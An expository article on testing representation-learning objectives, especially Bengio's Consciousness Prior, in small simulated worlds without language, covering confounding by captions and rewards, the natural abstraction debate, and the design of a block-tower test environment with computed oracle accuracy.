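# Testing learning objectives in toy environments without language

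## The proposal to test learning objectives in small worlds without language

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal weights to minimise or maximise one quantity, the training objective. In the process it often learns to track things that nobody labelled for it, such as the position of an object in a video. Training a network on human text cannot show whether the objective caused it to learn such a concept, because the text already contains the concept's name. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended testing an objective of his own in a small simulated world without language. The experimenter would choose a world whose underlying concepts are already known, train the network in it, and check whether the network has learned those concepts.

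### The basic notions, in a labyrinth

In *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (2018), which Bengio co-wrote, François-Lavet and Precup trained a network on a labyrinth small enough to illustrate the basic notions. Each picture of the labyrinth measures 48 by 48 pixels. A simulated agent moves six pixels up, down, left or right unless a wall stops it, and it receives no reward. Because the walls never move, the simulator needs only the agent's row and column to draw any picture. Variables like these, from which a simulator generates what the network observes, are called factors.

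The encoder is the part of the network that takes in the picture. Here it turns 2,304 pixel values into a pair of numbers, the network's representation of the picture. The objective combines the error in predicting the next pair, given the current pair and the agent's move, with terms that keep the pairs for different pictures apart. After the network had trained on 5,000 random moves, the pairs formed a sensible map of the labyrinth when plotted on a plane, although nothing in the training specified rows or columns.

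A representation is disentangled if a simple operation recovers each factor separately from the others. If the first number rises with the agent's column whatever the row, and the second rises with the row whatever the column, then reading one number is enough to recover either factor. The pair can also encode the same information in a scrambled form that only a complicated calculation can undo. Researchers use a probe to distinguish the two cases. They freeze the encoder, feed it pictures for which they know the agent's column, and train a small, often linear, model to predict the column from the representation. François-Lavet and Precup had only two numbers to inspect, so they could plot them instead.

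Some concepts are not stored in the simulator. Bengio's example is whether a pile of blocks will fall on or off a table. People can easily predict this, but not where each block will land. A variable like this, which summarises many details of the input and still predicts what matters, is a high-level abstraction.

### Bengio's advice to experimenters

The theory was new and could develop in many directions, so Bengio wanted toy experiments that run quickly and are easy to analyse. The analysis is easy because the experimenter starts with a "preconceived idea of what concepts would be the most appropriate to disentangle". In the labyrinth, the experimenter knows before training begins to look for row and column.

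He left out natural language input at first because he expected it to help an agent form better abstractions. Without it, any success must come from "the training objective and the training framework alone". He added that babies learn some intuitive physics without linguistic guidance. But a network that passes such a test shows only that the objective and the framework together are sufficient. Attributing the success to the objective requires a further comparison that changes only the objective.

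Bengio also preferred unsupervised reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning an agent learns to act from rewards, which normally come from a task. He suggested an intrinsic reward instead, one that favours finding out how the environment works. François-Lavet and Precup's second environment shows a problem with task rewards. An agent moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, and its network represents the scene with three numbers. The scene has three underlying features: the paddle's position and the block's two coordinates. But the reward for catching depends on exactly those features, so it is hard to say how much prediction contributed to the representation. This problem does not arise in the labyrinth, which has no reward.

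His last piece of advice was to choose a world that contains abstractions with high predictive power, as the pile of blocks does. The future pixels of such a scene are very uncertain, but a few aspects of its future are nearly certain and strongly affect what comes next or what the agent should do. An objective that works on abstractions can therefore have an advantage over one that predicts pixels.

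### The objective the tests were for

The "consciousness" in Bengio's title means attention, the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them for reasoning, report and action. He set aside questions of subjective experience. In machine learning, a "prior" is an assumption about what good solutions look like. Bengio assumed that in a good representation, a few variables are enough to make a statement about the world that is true, highly probable or very useful for a decision.

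He built this out of two states. The large one, h, is the representation, which a recurrent network F computes from the current observation s and its own previous output:

h(t) = F(s(t), h(t−1))

The small one, c, holds the few elements that an attention mechanism C selects from h, given the previous selection and some random noise z:

c(t) = C(h(t), c(t−1), z(t))

The noise makes the selection vary, so that the agent can explore different interpretations or plans. A third network, the verifier, then compares a later h with an earlier c and outputs a single number:

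V(h(t), c(t−k))

The number indicates how consistent the two are and might estimate the probability that the earlier statement is true. In the blocks example, c at one moment contains a few elements that amount to "this pile will fall off the table". Some steps later, h reflects where the blocks ended up, and V should give the statement a high score if they are on the floor. Training passes the resulting error back into F as well, which makes V an objective for learning representations. It pushes the encoder towards variables about which short statements turn out to be true, and individual pixels are poor candidates for such variables.

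Bengio noted that if c stores only a predicted value and the prediction is badly wrong, the verifier may fail to find the part of h that the prediction was about, and so miss the error the network could learn most from. He therefore suggested storing each value with a key, which works like a variable's name, so that the verifier can match the keys and then compare the values.

### Why predictive value cannot steer attention

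Let B denote the attended elements and A the later elements they predict. For a given A, raising log P(A|B), the log-probability of A given B, is an ordinary training goal, and Bengio did not object to it. The problem arises when the same score also decides which A and B attention selects. He argued that the learner would then always settle on something trivially predictable, because the world has plenty of such things.

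A small calculation supports his point. With an accurate predictor, the average of log P(A|B) over many cases is minus the uncertainty that remains about A once B is known. If A is "the wall is still there", which is always true, no uncertainty remains and the score is zero, the highest possible. If A is instead whether a pile falls off the table, in a world where half of all piles do, and B predicts this correctly nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the score is −0.47, lower than the wall's.

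François-Lavet and Precup found a related failure in the encoder. If their objective had contained only the term for predicting the next pair of numbers, the best encoder would have mapped every picture to the same pair, because the next pair could then be predicted without error. When they stopped the encoder from learning from the terms that keep pairs apart, the representations tended to collapse to a single point.

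Bengio left open what should train attention instead. He suggested some form of entropy or diversity, so that attention would cover many variables, and in 2019 he added mutual information. The mutual information between A and B is the uncertainty about A before B is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. It fixes the problem in the example, since the wall now scores zero and the pile about 0.53 bits. But it would still give a high score to useless details that vary from scene to scene and then persist, such as the grain of the table's wood, because their past predicts their future perfectly.

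He thought the agent's actual reward should ultimately teach it what to attend to. This is in tension with his advice on experiments, because a test without a task reward removes that signal. The intrinsic reward then has to guide attention instead, and the 2017 text does not specify one.

### What changed in the 2019 revision

Bengio posted the first version in September 2017 and a substantially rewritten one in December 2019. He kept most of the experimental advice but softened it slightly, changing his claim that it "would be better" to start without language to "might be better". He cut a paragraph that had asked for comparisons with two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly towards reward, and model-based methods, which learn to predict the next observation and the reward. In that paragraph he had also pointed out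 that in a toy problem one can compute the best possible solution, the oracle, and so know how far any system falls short of it.

The revision is more tentative about the verifier, describing it as something "we could introduce", and relies more on an assumption about the world. Bengio now assumes that the joint probability of all high-level variables is a product of many functions, each strongly linking only a few variables. Statisticians call this a sparse factor graph, where "factors" means the functions rather than the simulator's variables. His main evidence was natural language, because a sentence links a few concepts and is worth saying only if it conveys something definite.

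In both versions, "disentangled" means that a simple transformation of h can select the information about one factor. The 2019 text adds that this does not generally require the factors to be statistically independent, although some work on disentangling had assumed that it does. People have separate concepts of forks and knives, for example, even though the two tend to appear together. Bengio (2019) made the same point with a ball and a hand in his slides for a talk that December, *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*. A measure that rewards independence would therefore give a lower score to a network that had correctly learned that two things go together.

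Another addition was a proposal to judge these ideas by how quickly a system learns and how well it handles situations unlike its training data. Both measure performance, and a system can do well on them without anyone checking which concepts its representation contains.

### The tests that followed

The most direct attempt, AI-ON (2017), began within months. This open research project, which listed Bengio as one of its three contacts, planned to test the prior on an extended version of a simulated billiards task. The system would only watch, and would have to track objects even though the pixels it saw were highly unpredictable. The project page describes the plan but lists no results.

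Published work mostly built the idea of a bottleneck into the network's architecture. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), Goyal, Lamb, Bengio and colleagues split a recurrent network into modules that run mostly independently. At each step the modules compete for the input, and only the winners update their state. One task was to read a short string, wait through blank inputs and then reproduce the string. Modular networks trained with 50 blank steps still made no measurable error with 200, while the error of an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) with the same state size rose from 0.00 to 3.56. Limiting how many modules update seems to matter. In an earlier table of these results on Bengio's slides, a network with five of its six modules active had an error of 3.5, no better than the LSTM, while networks with four or fewer active had an error of 0.00.

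Goyal and colleagues also used simulated bouncing balls, similar to the world AI-ON had planned. They trained networks to predict the next video frame with four balls and tested them with six to eight. The modular network predicted the motion better than the LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size barely changed the gap. Because both networks had the same objective, the gain is good evidence for the architecture as an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well). It provides little evidence about what a learning objective can lead a network to discover.

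Much the same holds for *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which Bengio also co-authored. Its agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid while avoiding lava, and plans using only 8 of the 64 cells at a time. It did about as well as an otherwise similar agent that used all 64 on grids like those in training, and clearly better on rotated grids with different amounts of lava. Some of the advice that Bengio had dropped reappears here. Dynamic programming can solve these worlds exactly, and the comparisons include standard agents with and without a model. But task reward helped shape the representation, and each cell reached the network as a separate object, so the network didn't have to learn to divide the world into objects. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained the encoder on a million random moves without reward and then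 froze it, the agent learned later and performed worse on the training tasks.

Other researchers borrowed the split between a large state and a small one. *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019) runs one network over a full graph and another over the part that attention selects. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the work on attention-based planning.

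Goyal and colleagues trained on ordinary prediction, classification and reward objectives. Zhao and colleagues combined value estimation with predictions of the next state, the reward and the end of the episode. Neither group included a verifier V that scores an earlier c against a later h. François-Lavet and Precup did not include one either, though their labyrinth otherwise meets much of Bengio's advice. Nobody in this line of work has yet used the experiment Bengio proposed to test the objective he described.

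The experiment closest in spirit to this proposal tested a different objective. Bengio's 2019 slides include a maze experiment by Thomas and colleagues, including Bengio, in which the agent can move in four directions and toggle switches. The agent's intrinsic reward is high when an action changes the representation in one particular way and not in others, so it gains by finding parts of the world that it can control separately. With a fixed formula for measuring change, which required each kind of change to be a constant shift in the representation, the method identified the directions of movement but missed the switches, while with a learned measure it identified both. The experiment used no language and no task reward for finding the switches, and whether the method identified them depended on a detail of how the objective scored change.

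## Why language is left out, and what else can give the concepts away

Bengio excludes language from the first experiments because words can give the concepts away to the learner. Several other things an experimenter might put into the training can do the same.

### The argument from confounding

Words already divide the world into human concepts. English has a word for a table but none for the left half of a table together with the air beside it. Over many generations, speakers have kept the distinctions they found useful, and anyone who learns the language learns those distinctions too.

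Training on words rewards a network for adopting the same division. In the world where half of all piles of blocks fall off the table, suppose each video has a caption, "it fell" or "it stayed", which the network must predict from the opening frames. A network that ignores how the blocks are stacked can only guess, with an average loss of one bit per caption. If it predicts the outcome correctly nine times in ten, the loss drops to about 0.47 bits. The captions therefore push the network towards this division, whatever it learns from the pixels through the objective under test.

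So if a probe later finds the abstraction, the experimenter cannot tell whether that objective was enough by itself to produce it or contributed nothing. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Two possible causes were present, and the result looks the same whichever was responsible.

Bengio's own account of sentences supports the argument. He suggested a further network, U, that turns the small state c into an utterance one step at a time:

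u(t) = U(c(t), u(t−1))

A sentence mentions only a few things. If an agent hears a human teacher describe what it is attending to, the elements of its representation become more likely to match concepts that a single word or phrase can express. This is a form of weak supervision, a training signal that only hints at the right answer. The hint is especially valuable in Bengio's theory because he left open what should train attention to select the right elements. A human speaker has already selected them, so an agent that learned from sentences would get from people an answer that his objective had yet to provide.

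Goyal and Bengio's *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) assumes that people can generally put into words the high-level variables they use in conscious thought, though much of what the brain knows is hard to express in language. If that is right, text is most likely to name, and so give away, the abstractions an experimenter most wants to find.

### A workspace inside a language model

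A finding from July 2026 looks at first like a success for Bengio's idea. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. Such a model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the researchers looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later. They began by measuring how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer:

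J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activity in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying J(ℓ) by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens gives one direction for each token. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that combine a few of these directions.

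The J-space holds a small part of the model's activity, but much of the model's reasoning happens there. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and the franc as the old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish. This resembles Bengio's split between a large state h and a small state c that is available for report and reasoning, although nobody built the split into this model's architecture.

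The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that information becomes conscious in the brain when a "global workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suggested that such a workspace may be "a universal computational solution" to the problem of flexible processing, since a similar structure emerged in Claude through training.

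We cannot tell from the experiment whether the objective or the text produced the structure. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that predicting the next token is enough by itself, because the structure was present before the model was trained to be an assistant. That rules out assistant training as the cause, but the model had still learned to predict tokens that came largely from human writing. Separating the two causes would require training a model with the same objective on data without human concepts, which the study did not do.

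Training on text might explain even the general form of the workspace. A typical sentence involves only a few concepts, as Bengio noted in 2017, so keeping a few concepts ready for use should help a model predict sentences. The method also identifies only concepts that have a token. Two other responses that Anthropic published alongside the neuroscientists' in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) discuss this limit. Butlin and colleagues called the dependence on the token vocabulary the central issue with the J-space. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued that tokens only approximate the underlying concepts. For example, a model that reads numbers digit by digit probably has a concept of twenty-two but no token for it. Nanda also reproduced the core results in Qwen 3.6 27B, which makes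 them more secure, but Qwen is also a language model, so language remains a confound.

Gurnee and colleagues offered two explanations for why the workspace is so verbal. The model can act only by producing tokens, and most of its input is also tokens. If the outputs are responsible, a language model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace. This prediction is worth testing, although a model that learned to draw from captioned pictures would still have learned from words.

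### Why it matters whether concepts need text

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It would be easier if the systems already had concepts close to human ones, since people could then refer to those concepts when saying what they want. Language models had human text to learn from, but a system that learns mainly from sensors or its own exploration might form different concepts.

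In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a hypothesis that makes three claims. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it, as the temperature and pressure of a gas do for most purposes. Second, these summaries are the high-level concepts that people use. Third, a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

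*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of abstraction. This distinction matters for experiments because different networks might converge on the same concepts even if Wentworth's mathematics describes them badly. The paper gives formal proofs of several of his results, but criticises the project's progress, its relevance to alignment and its research methods.

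One reader objected to Wentworth's post by distinguishing a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries help with prediction, from the much stronger claim that only one set of summaries is natural. Another pointed out that people in the same environment form different concepts when their tools differ. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators sail between two islands by tracking a third, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge because they were thinking in terms of maps seen from above.

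Wentworth replied that not every mind will use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need a concept of snow. He claimed that natural abstractions are distinct enough from one another that two people with a concept of snow will have the same one. He argued that this is why a person can learn what someone else means by a word from relatively few examples. The reply fits the case of snow better than that of the navigators, who represented the same voyage differently.

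Both sides of this dispute expect language models to share human concepts, since the models learned from human text, so observing that they do cannot settle it. One of the commenters welcomed this effect, noting that pictures with English captions would lead a system to learn English-language abstractions. That may help anyone trying to build an understandable system, but it makes it hard to test whether the concepts would have appeared without human language. A world without language provides a better test, at least for concepts that depend mostly on the thing itself, as the concept of a tree may. The concept of justice probably also depends on human instincts and history.

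### What counts as linguistic input

An experimenter can decide whether a signal is linguistic by imagining that people had sorted the same scenes into different categories. If that would change the symbols the network receives or has to produce, the signal is linguistic. The test applies to everything that has shaped the network's weights, including any earlier training.

| Signal | Linguistic? | Reason |
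|---|---|---|
| Captions | Yes | Different categories would mean different words |
| Class labels | Yes | A label is a one-word caption, even if the computer stores it as a number |
| Written goals, such as "go to the red door" | Yes | The goal names an object and the property that picks it out |
| An encoder pretrained with text | Yes | Its weights keep the effect of the text, even if the new training has none |
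| Game moves written as tokens | For some concepts | The notation names some features of the game and omits others |
| Pixels, and a record of the agent's own moves | No | They would be the same whatever categories people used |

A chess example mentioned by Dehaene and Naccache shows why game moves are a borderline case. Karvonen (2024) studied a language model trained only on games in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model contained a geometric encoding of the 8-by-8 board and an estimate of the opponent's skill rating. The notation names each square by its column and row, which helped the model with the board's layout. But a move does not list which squares are currently occupied, so the model had to work that out from all the moves so far. For both chess and Othello move sequences, it makes sense to decide separately for each concept whether the notation gives it away.

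Researchers can also introduce words when they examine a trained network. Doing so cannot put a concept into the network, but it can limit which concepts they find, as the token vocabulary did in the Claude study.

### Other ways human concepts get in

Human concepts can still reach a network in several ways after every word is removed. The most familiar is through rewards, as in the game of falling blocks. One of Wentworth's commenters argued that an organism should develop concepts that group situations by the reward they lead to. A child, for instance, finds the difference between children and adults natural because adults can do much more to help or hinder the child. If a person designs the reward, training favors learning that person's grouping.

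Recordings of human play have a similar effect, even without an explicit reward. People walk towards doors, pick up tools and avoid cliffs, so the recordings contain more of what players consider important. A network that predicts them well has to learn something about human goals. Random moves, like those in the labyrinth, don't reveal human goals, but they may rarely reach the interesting parts of a larger world.

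Image augmentations are easier to overlook. Many methods for learning without labels alter a picture in two different ways and train the network to give both versions similar representations. DINO, a widely used example, changes the picture's colours, crops and resizes it, flips it horizontally, turns it grey, blurs it and inverts some of its brightness values. This builds in the experimenter's assumption that none of these changes affects what the picture shows, which is reasonable for recognising a dog. In the labyrinth, however, a horizontal flip moves the agent from the first column to the last, and the objective would train the encoder to ignore the difference. If a probe then failed to find the column, the augmentation could be the cause.

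The simulator itself can give the concepts away, and nobody can prevent this entirely. A programmer who writes a world with variables for position, colour and shape has already decided what there is to discover. If those variables also change independently of one another, the world is simpler than the one in which people learned their concepts. Bengio's proposal requires known concepts, so it comes with this limitation. Success shows that an objective can recover the variables that generated a world, but not whether it would find human concepts in a world that nobody had divided up beforehand.

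### What infants and head cameras show

Bengio used babies as an example of learning without linguistic guidance. Infants can group objects, separate them from their surroundings and predict some physical events well before their first birthday, when few of them can say much. But the comparison is imperfect because infants hear speech long before they produce any, and some developmental psychologists think they are born with structure for representing objects, agents and space. If so, evolution supplied part of what a learning objective would have to discover.

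Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks that had no such built-in structure. They used a total of 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 31 months, and trained networks on each child's recordings separately and on all three children's together. The networks received single frames without sound or labels. Most were vision transformers, a general-purpose architecture, and these began without even built-in information about which parts of an image are next to each other.

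After training, Orhan and Lake froze the networks and tested them on nine tasks. Seven involved classifying images and two involved marking out objects. For eight of the nine, they trained a simple linear readout. They reported each score as a percentage of the score achieved by a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs.

| Training data (DINO, same architecture) | Average score relative to full ImageNet |
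|---|---|
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| All three children | 70.2% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| No training | 18.6% |

The gap between the untrained network and the others is good evidence that a general-purpose learner can get useful visual categories from a child's view without words or innate knowledge of objects. The networks learned these categories from recordings that add up to only about 40 days of waking life. But they relied more on the background than the ImageNet network did, and versions trained to complete half-hidden pictures had trouble with fine details such as a dog's legs.

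The study provides much less evidence about Bengio's example. None of the nine tasks asked a network to predict a physical event, so the results don't show that it had learned intuitive physics. Human choices also affected the training, through DINO's augmentations and through the children, who decided where to go and what to look at. Orhan and Lake also tried masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden patches of an image and need only cropping and flipping as augmentations. These did worse than DINO, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to augmentations.

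### Adding language back as a separate arm

Leaving language out shows what an objective can do without it. An experimenter can find out what language contributes by training a second group of networks on the same observations with words added. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, using two existing networks with the same architecture. Both had learned from the recordings of child S. One, CVCL, had learned to match 600,285 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances that adults had spoken to the child. The other had learned from the video alone, using DINO.

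Ke and colleagues first matched individual neurons with words. To test the word "rug", they picked the neuron that matched it best, showed the network four pictures, and counted the answer as correct if the picture of a rug activated that neuron most strongly. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Objects | Video and speech | Video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the speech | 79.5% | 77.5% |
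| Not named in the speech | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| All | 77.8% | 77.7% |

Speech was associated with a gain of two points on the objects it named and a loss of about one point on the others. At least for these everyday objects, most of what the test measured seems to have come from the video. The figures cover only objects for which the researchers found a matching neuron, slightly under half of the 200 classes for CVCL. Even a network with random weights had neurons that seemed to match about 28% of the classes, so the matching is loose. Ke and colleagues also matched neurons with words using CLIP, which had learned from captioned images, so their method was bound to favour concepts with names.

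A larger problem is that the two networks differed in their objective as well as in their exposure to speech, so language might have helped while the change of objective hurt, or the reverse. In a small simulated world, an experimenter can make a cleaner comparison by testing two objectives, each with and without captions, on identical observations. Suppose that without captions a probe recovers the agent's column in 60% of pictures under one objective and 90% under the other, and that with captions it reaches 95% under both. An experimenter who ran only the captioned versions would conclude that the objectives were equally good.

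Two further groups would show how the captions help. In one, the experimenter shuffles the captions so they no longer match the pictures, which keeps the words and the extra training task but removes the information about each picture. In the other, the captions mention the agent's row but never its column. If the probe also recovers the column better than it does without captions, the captions have helped the network learn a concept they never mention.

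## Building a small environment with known concepts

Bengio described his pile of blocks in a few sentences. To train a network on it, an experimenter also has to decide how many blocks there are, what makes them fall, what input the network gets, and how well a perfect predictor could do. A tower of six equal blocks on a small table, seen from the side, is enough to work through these decisions.

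### Factors, abstraction and dynamics

The first step is to list the factors. The bottom block always stands in the same place. Each of the five blocks above it has one of nine left-right offsets from the block beneath it, from −0.6 to 0.6 of a block's width in steps of 0.15. This gives 9^5 = 59,049 different towers. The blocks' colours, the lighting and the grain of the table are factors too, but they affect only how the scene looks.

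The experimenter then chooses the abstraction the network should discover, here whether the tower falls. *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018) uses an exact rule for towers with one block on each level. Such a tower stands if, at every joint between two blocks, the centre of mass of everything above the joint lies over the area where the two blocks touch. The simulator can therefore calculate the abstraction from the offsets without storing it as a factor.

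The simulator applies the rule, then reverses the result in 5% of cases, as an unseen draught might. If the tower stands, its blocks stay where they were. If it falls, each block lands independently in one of 20 floor cells, with an equal chance of landing in each. Real blocks would scatter less evenly, but this simplification keeps the arithmetic exact. A ball then rolls along the floor and stops at the first block in its way, or reaches the far side if there is none.

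### Why the fall is a good concept to look for

The fall is predictable although the details are not. The landing positions of six blocks carry 6 × log2(20) ≈ 25.9 bits, and nothing in the starting picture reduces that number. Whether the tower falls carries at most 1 bit, which it reaches when half of all towers fall. The starting offsets settle the outcome except for the random reversals, which leave

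−0.05 × log2(0.05) − 0.95 × log2(0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

No predictor can be right about the fall more than 95% of the time, but for each landing position the limit is 5%.

These numbers also show why an objective might miss the abstraction. A network that predicts the whole final scene without using stability faces an average of 1 + 0.5 × 25.9 ≈ 14.0 bits of uncertainty, because half the towers scatter. Using stability perfectly reduces this to about 13.3 bits, so discovering the most important fact about the scene improves the network's score by only about 5%.

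Because of the ball, the tower's fall affects what happens later in the episode. A network that represents the tower as fallen can predict that the ball will not cross, whichever cells the blocks landed in. Without the ball or something like it, an agent would gain little from remembering the fall.

The abstraction should also take some work to find. If the simulator drew unstable towers in red, the network could copy the answer from a few pixels. A less obvious shortcut is to check whether each block would balance on the one directly beneath it with nothing on top. In the 2018 study, this "local stability" influenced the network's predictions about the whole tower. The two can disagree in either direction:

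- If every block sits 0.3 of a width to the right of the one beneath, each would balance by itself. But the upper five blocks together have their centre of mass 0.9 widths from the middle of the bottom block, well beyond its edge at 0.5, so the tower falls.
- If the second block sticks out by 0.6 and the other four stand in a column 0.45 back from it, the second block would tip over by itself. But the upper five together balance at 0.24, so the tower stands.

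The researchers built 4,000 towers in four groups, one for each combination of local and global stability. If an experimenter draws equally from the four groups, the shortcut of guessing one kind of stability from the other gives the right answer only half the time.

### Independent and correlated factors

Drawing equally from the four groups also makes the offsets dependent on each other. Among standing towers, a block far to the right makes it more likely that another block sits further left.

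Many test worlds keep all factors independent. This makes results easier to interpret, because a probe for one factor cannot succeed by detecting another. If blue blocks always sat on top, for instance, a probe for height might only be detecting colour.

But a network cannot identify the experimenter's factors from their independence alone, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose two offsets, a and b, are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A network that learned these two combinations could account for the pictures as well as one that learned the offsets. The proof covers any continuous distribution of independent factors and any method trained only on separate, unlabelled pictures. Recovering the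 experimenter's factors therefore requires something more, such as a bias in the network that favours them or extra structure in the data.

Correlations can make the problem worse. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) studied methods that assume the dimensions of a representation are independent. If the true factors are correlated, a disentangled representation can never reach the best possible fit under that assumption, so training favours an entangled one. Other objectives seem less sensitive. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) correlated up to three pairs of factors in a set of pictures of coloured shapes. One standard measure of disentanglement fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, a smaller change than the variation between training runs. Since the effect depends on the objective, the tower world is worth building both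 with and without correlated factors.

### What the network observes and does

The renderer turns the factors into observations. Pixels are closest to what Bengio had in mind, but they already contain similarities that a network doesn't have to learn. Two towers that differ by one small shift share most of their pixels, so even an untrained network will usually give them similar representations.

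One-hot observations remove this accidental similarity. Each state has its own input, which is 1 when the world is in that state and 0 otherwise, so all states are equally far apart. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, used one-hot observations so that any order in the representation had to come from learning the task. However, the tower would need 59,049 inputs. An arrangement of the tower missing from training would also switch on an input whose weights had never changed, so the network would have no basis for generalising to it. Giving each movable block its own nine inputs reduces the total to 45, but it also builds in the division of the scene into separate blocks.

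The experimenter can also hide part of the state. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces a world in which heavier blocks push lighter ones. In one version, the intensity of a block's colour shows its weight. In another, weight is not visible, and the agent has to move blocks to find out which are heavier. Hiding a factor makes the test more demanding, since no single picture contains the answer, but it also lowers the score a network can reach from pictures alone.

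Actions help an agent distinguish causes from coincidences. In a second world by Ke and colleagues, objects change colour according to a causal graph that the experimenter can specify. An action sets one object's colour regardless of what normally causes it, so any later change in another object must come from the action or from chance.

But the list of actions can reveal concepts to the network, much as captions can. The action "move block three" reveals that there is a block three, while "push at this height" does not. How the agent chooses its actions also matters, because random pushes might knock over most towers and upset the even split between standing and falling.

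### Adding nuisance detail

Nuisance detail is whatever the network should be able to ignore. Without it, even a poor objective may find the tower, because the picture contains nothing else. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) showed how much the kind of detail matters. In its toy environment, a dot moves around a square for 17 frames, each 28 by 28 pixels, and the network receives the dot's movement at every step as an action. The researchers added a background of random pixels or small photographs. They could set its brightness and choose whether it changed at every frame or stayed the same throughout a video.

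One experiment compared reconstruction, which trains a network to reproduce the pictures, with latent prediction, which trains it to predict its own future representation. The latent predictors were joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). When the background changed at every frame, the JEPAs captured a dot's position at least as well as reconstruction did. When the background stayed fixed, they failed to capture it, while reconstruction still worked at all but the highest brightness levels. Testing only one kind of background would have led to the wrong general conclusion about the objectives.

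An encoder that copies a fixed background, such as the grain of the table's wood, can predict its own future output perfectly. *H-JEPA* (2026) argues that this shows only that such an encoder would get a perfect score, not that training prefers it, and offers a stronger argument. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports the same failure in two architectures trained to tell true futures from false ones.

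For the tower, the experimenter should try at least a flickering background and a fixed one. A third option is an object that moves predictably, such as a turning fan. The analysis in *H-JEPA* does not distinguish such an object from a fixed background, so the object may mislead a network in the same way.

The amount of nuisance detail needs a number as well. In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026), researchers used the ratio

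SNR = Var(C s) / Var(D(σ d) + e)

Here, s is the signal the network should find, d is the distractor, and e is the remaining noise. C and D determine how strongly each part of s and d appears in the observation. The researchers varied only σ, the scale of the distractor, so they could attribute any change in the results to it.

### Calculating the best achievable score

Because the experimenter wrote the dynamics, they can calculate the accuracy of an oracle, a predictor that makes perfect use of everything the network observes. Bengio mentioned this oracle in 2017. For the tower, the oracle measures the offsets, applies the stability rule and is right 95% of the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore 95%, not 100%, and a network that reaches 93% has learned almost everything there is to learn.

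If a network clearly outscores the oracle, the experiment has a mistake, such as a first frame in which the tower has already begun to move. With 10,000 test towers, luck typically shifts the score by about 0.2 percentage points, so if the oracle scores 95%, a network that scores 95.2% may just be lucky, but a score of 97% points to a mistake.

A probe's maximum accuracy depends on what it has to predict. It can reach 100% when predicting whether the tower is stable under the rule, because the offsets fully determine that. The 95% limit applies only to predicting the actual outcome. Hidden factors also change the limit. Suppose a tenth of the towers contain a lead block that looks like the others, and the visible offsets in those towers don't help predict the outcome. The maximum accuracy is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

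In more complicated worlds, nobody can calculate the oracle exactly, so researchers usually substitute a network that learns the concept directly from labels. This network only estimates the oracle. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) used one, and in the game Bowling it scored 0.95, slightly below the 0.96 of the paper's own method, which learned without labels.

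Training with labels also shows whether a network can extract the concept from the pictures at all. *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (Lerer et al., 2016) simulated block towers in a game engine and trained networks to judge their stability from pixels. In *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019), networks trained on the same task were right more than 80% of the time at moderate difficulty. Three-dimensional towers of more than ten blocks were harder because some blocks hid others. In a side view with one block on each level, no block hides another.

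### Reserving combinations for testing

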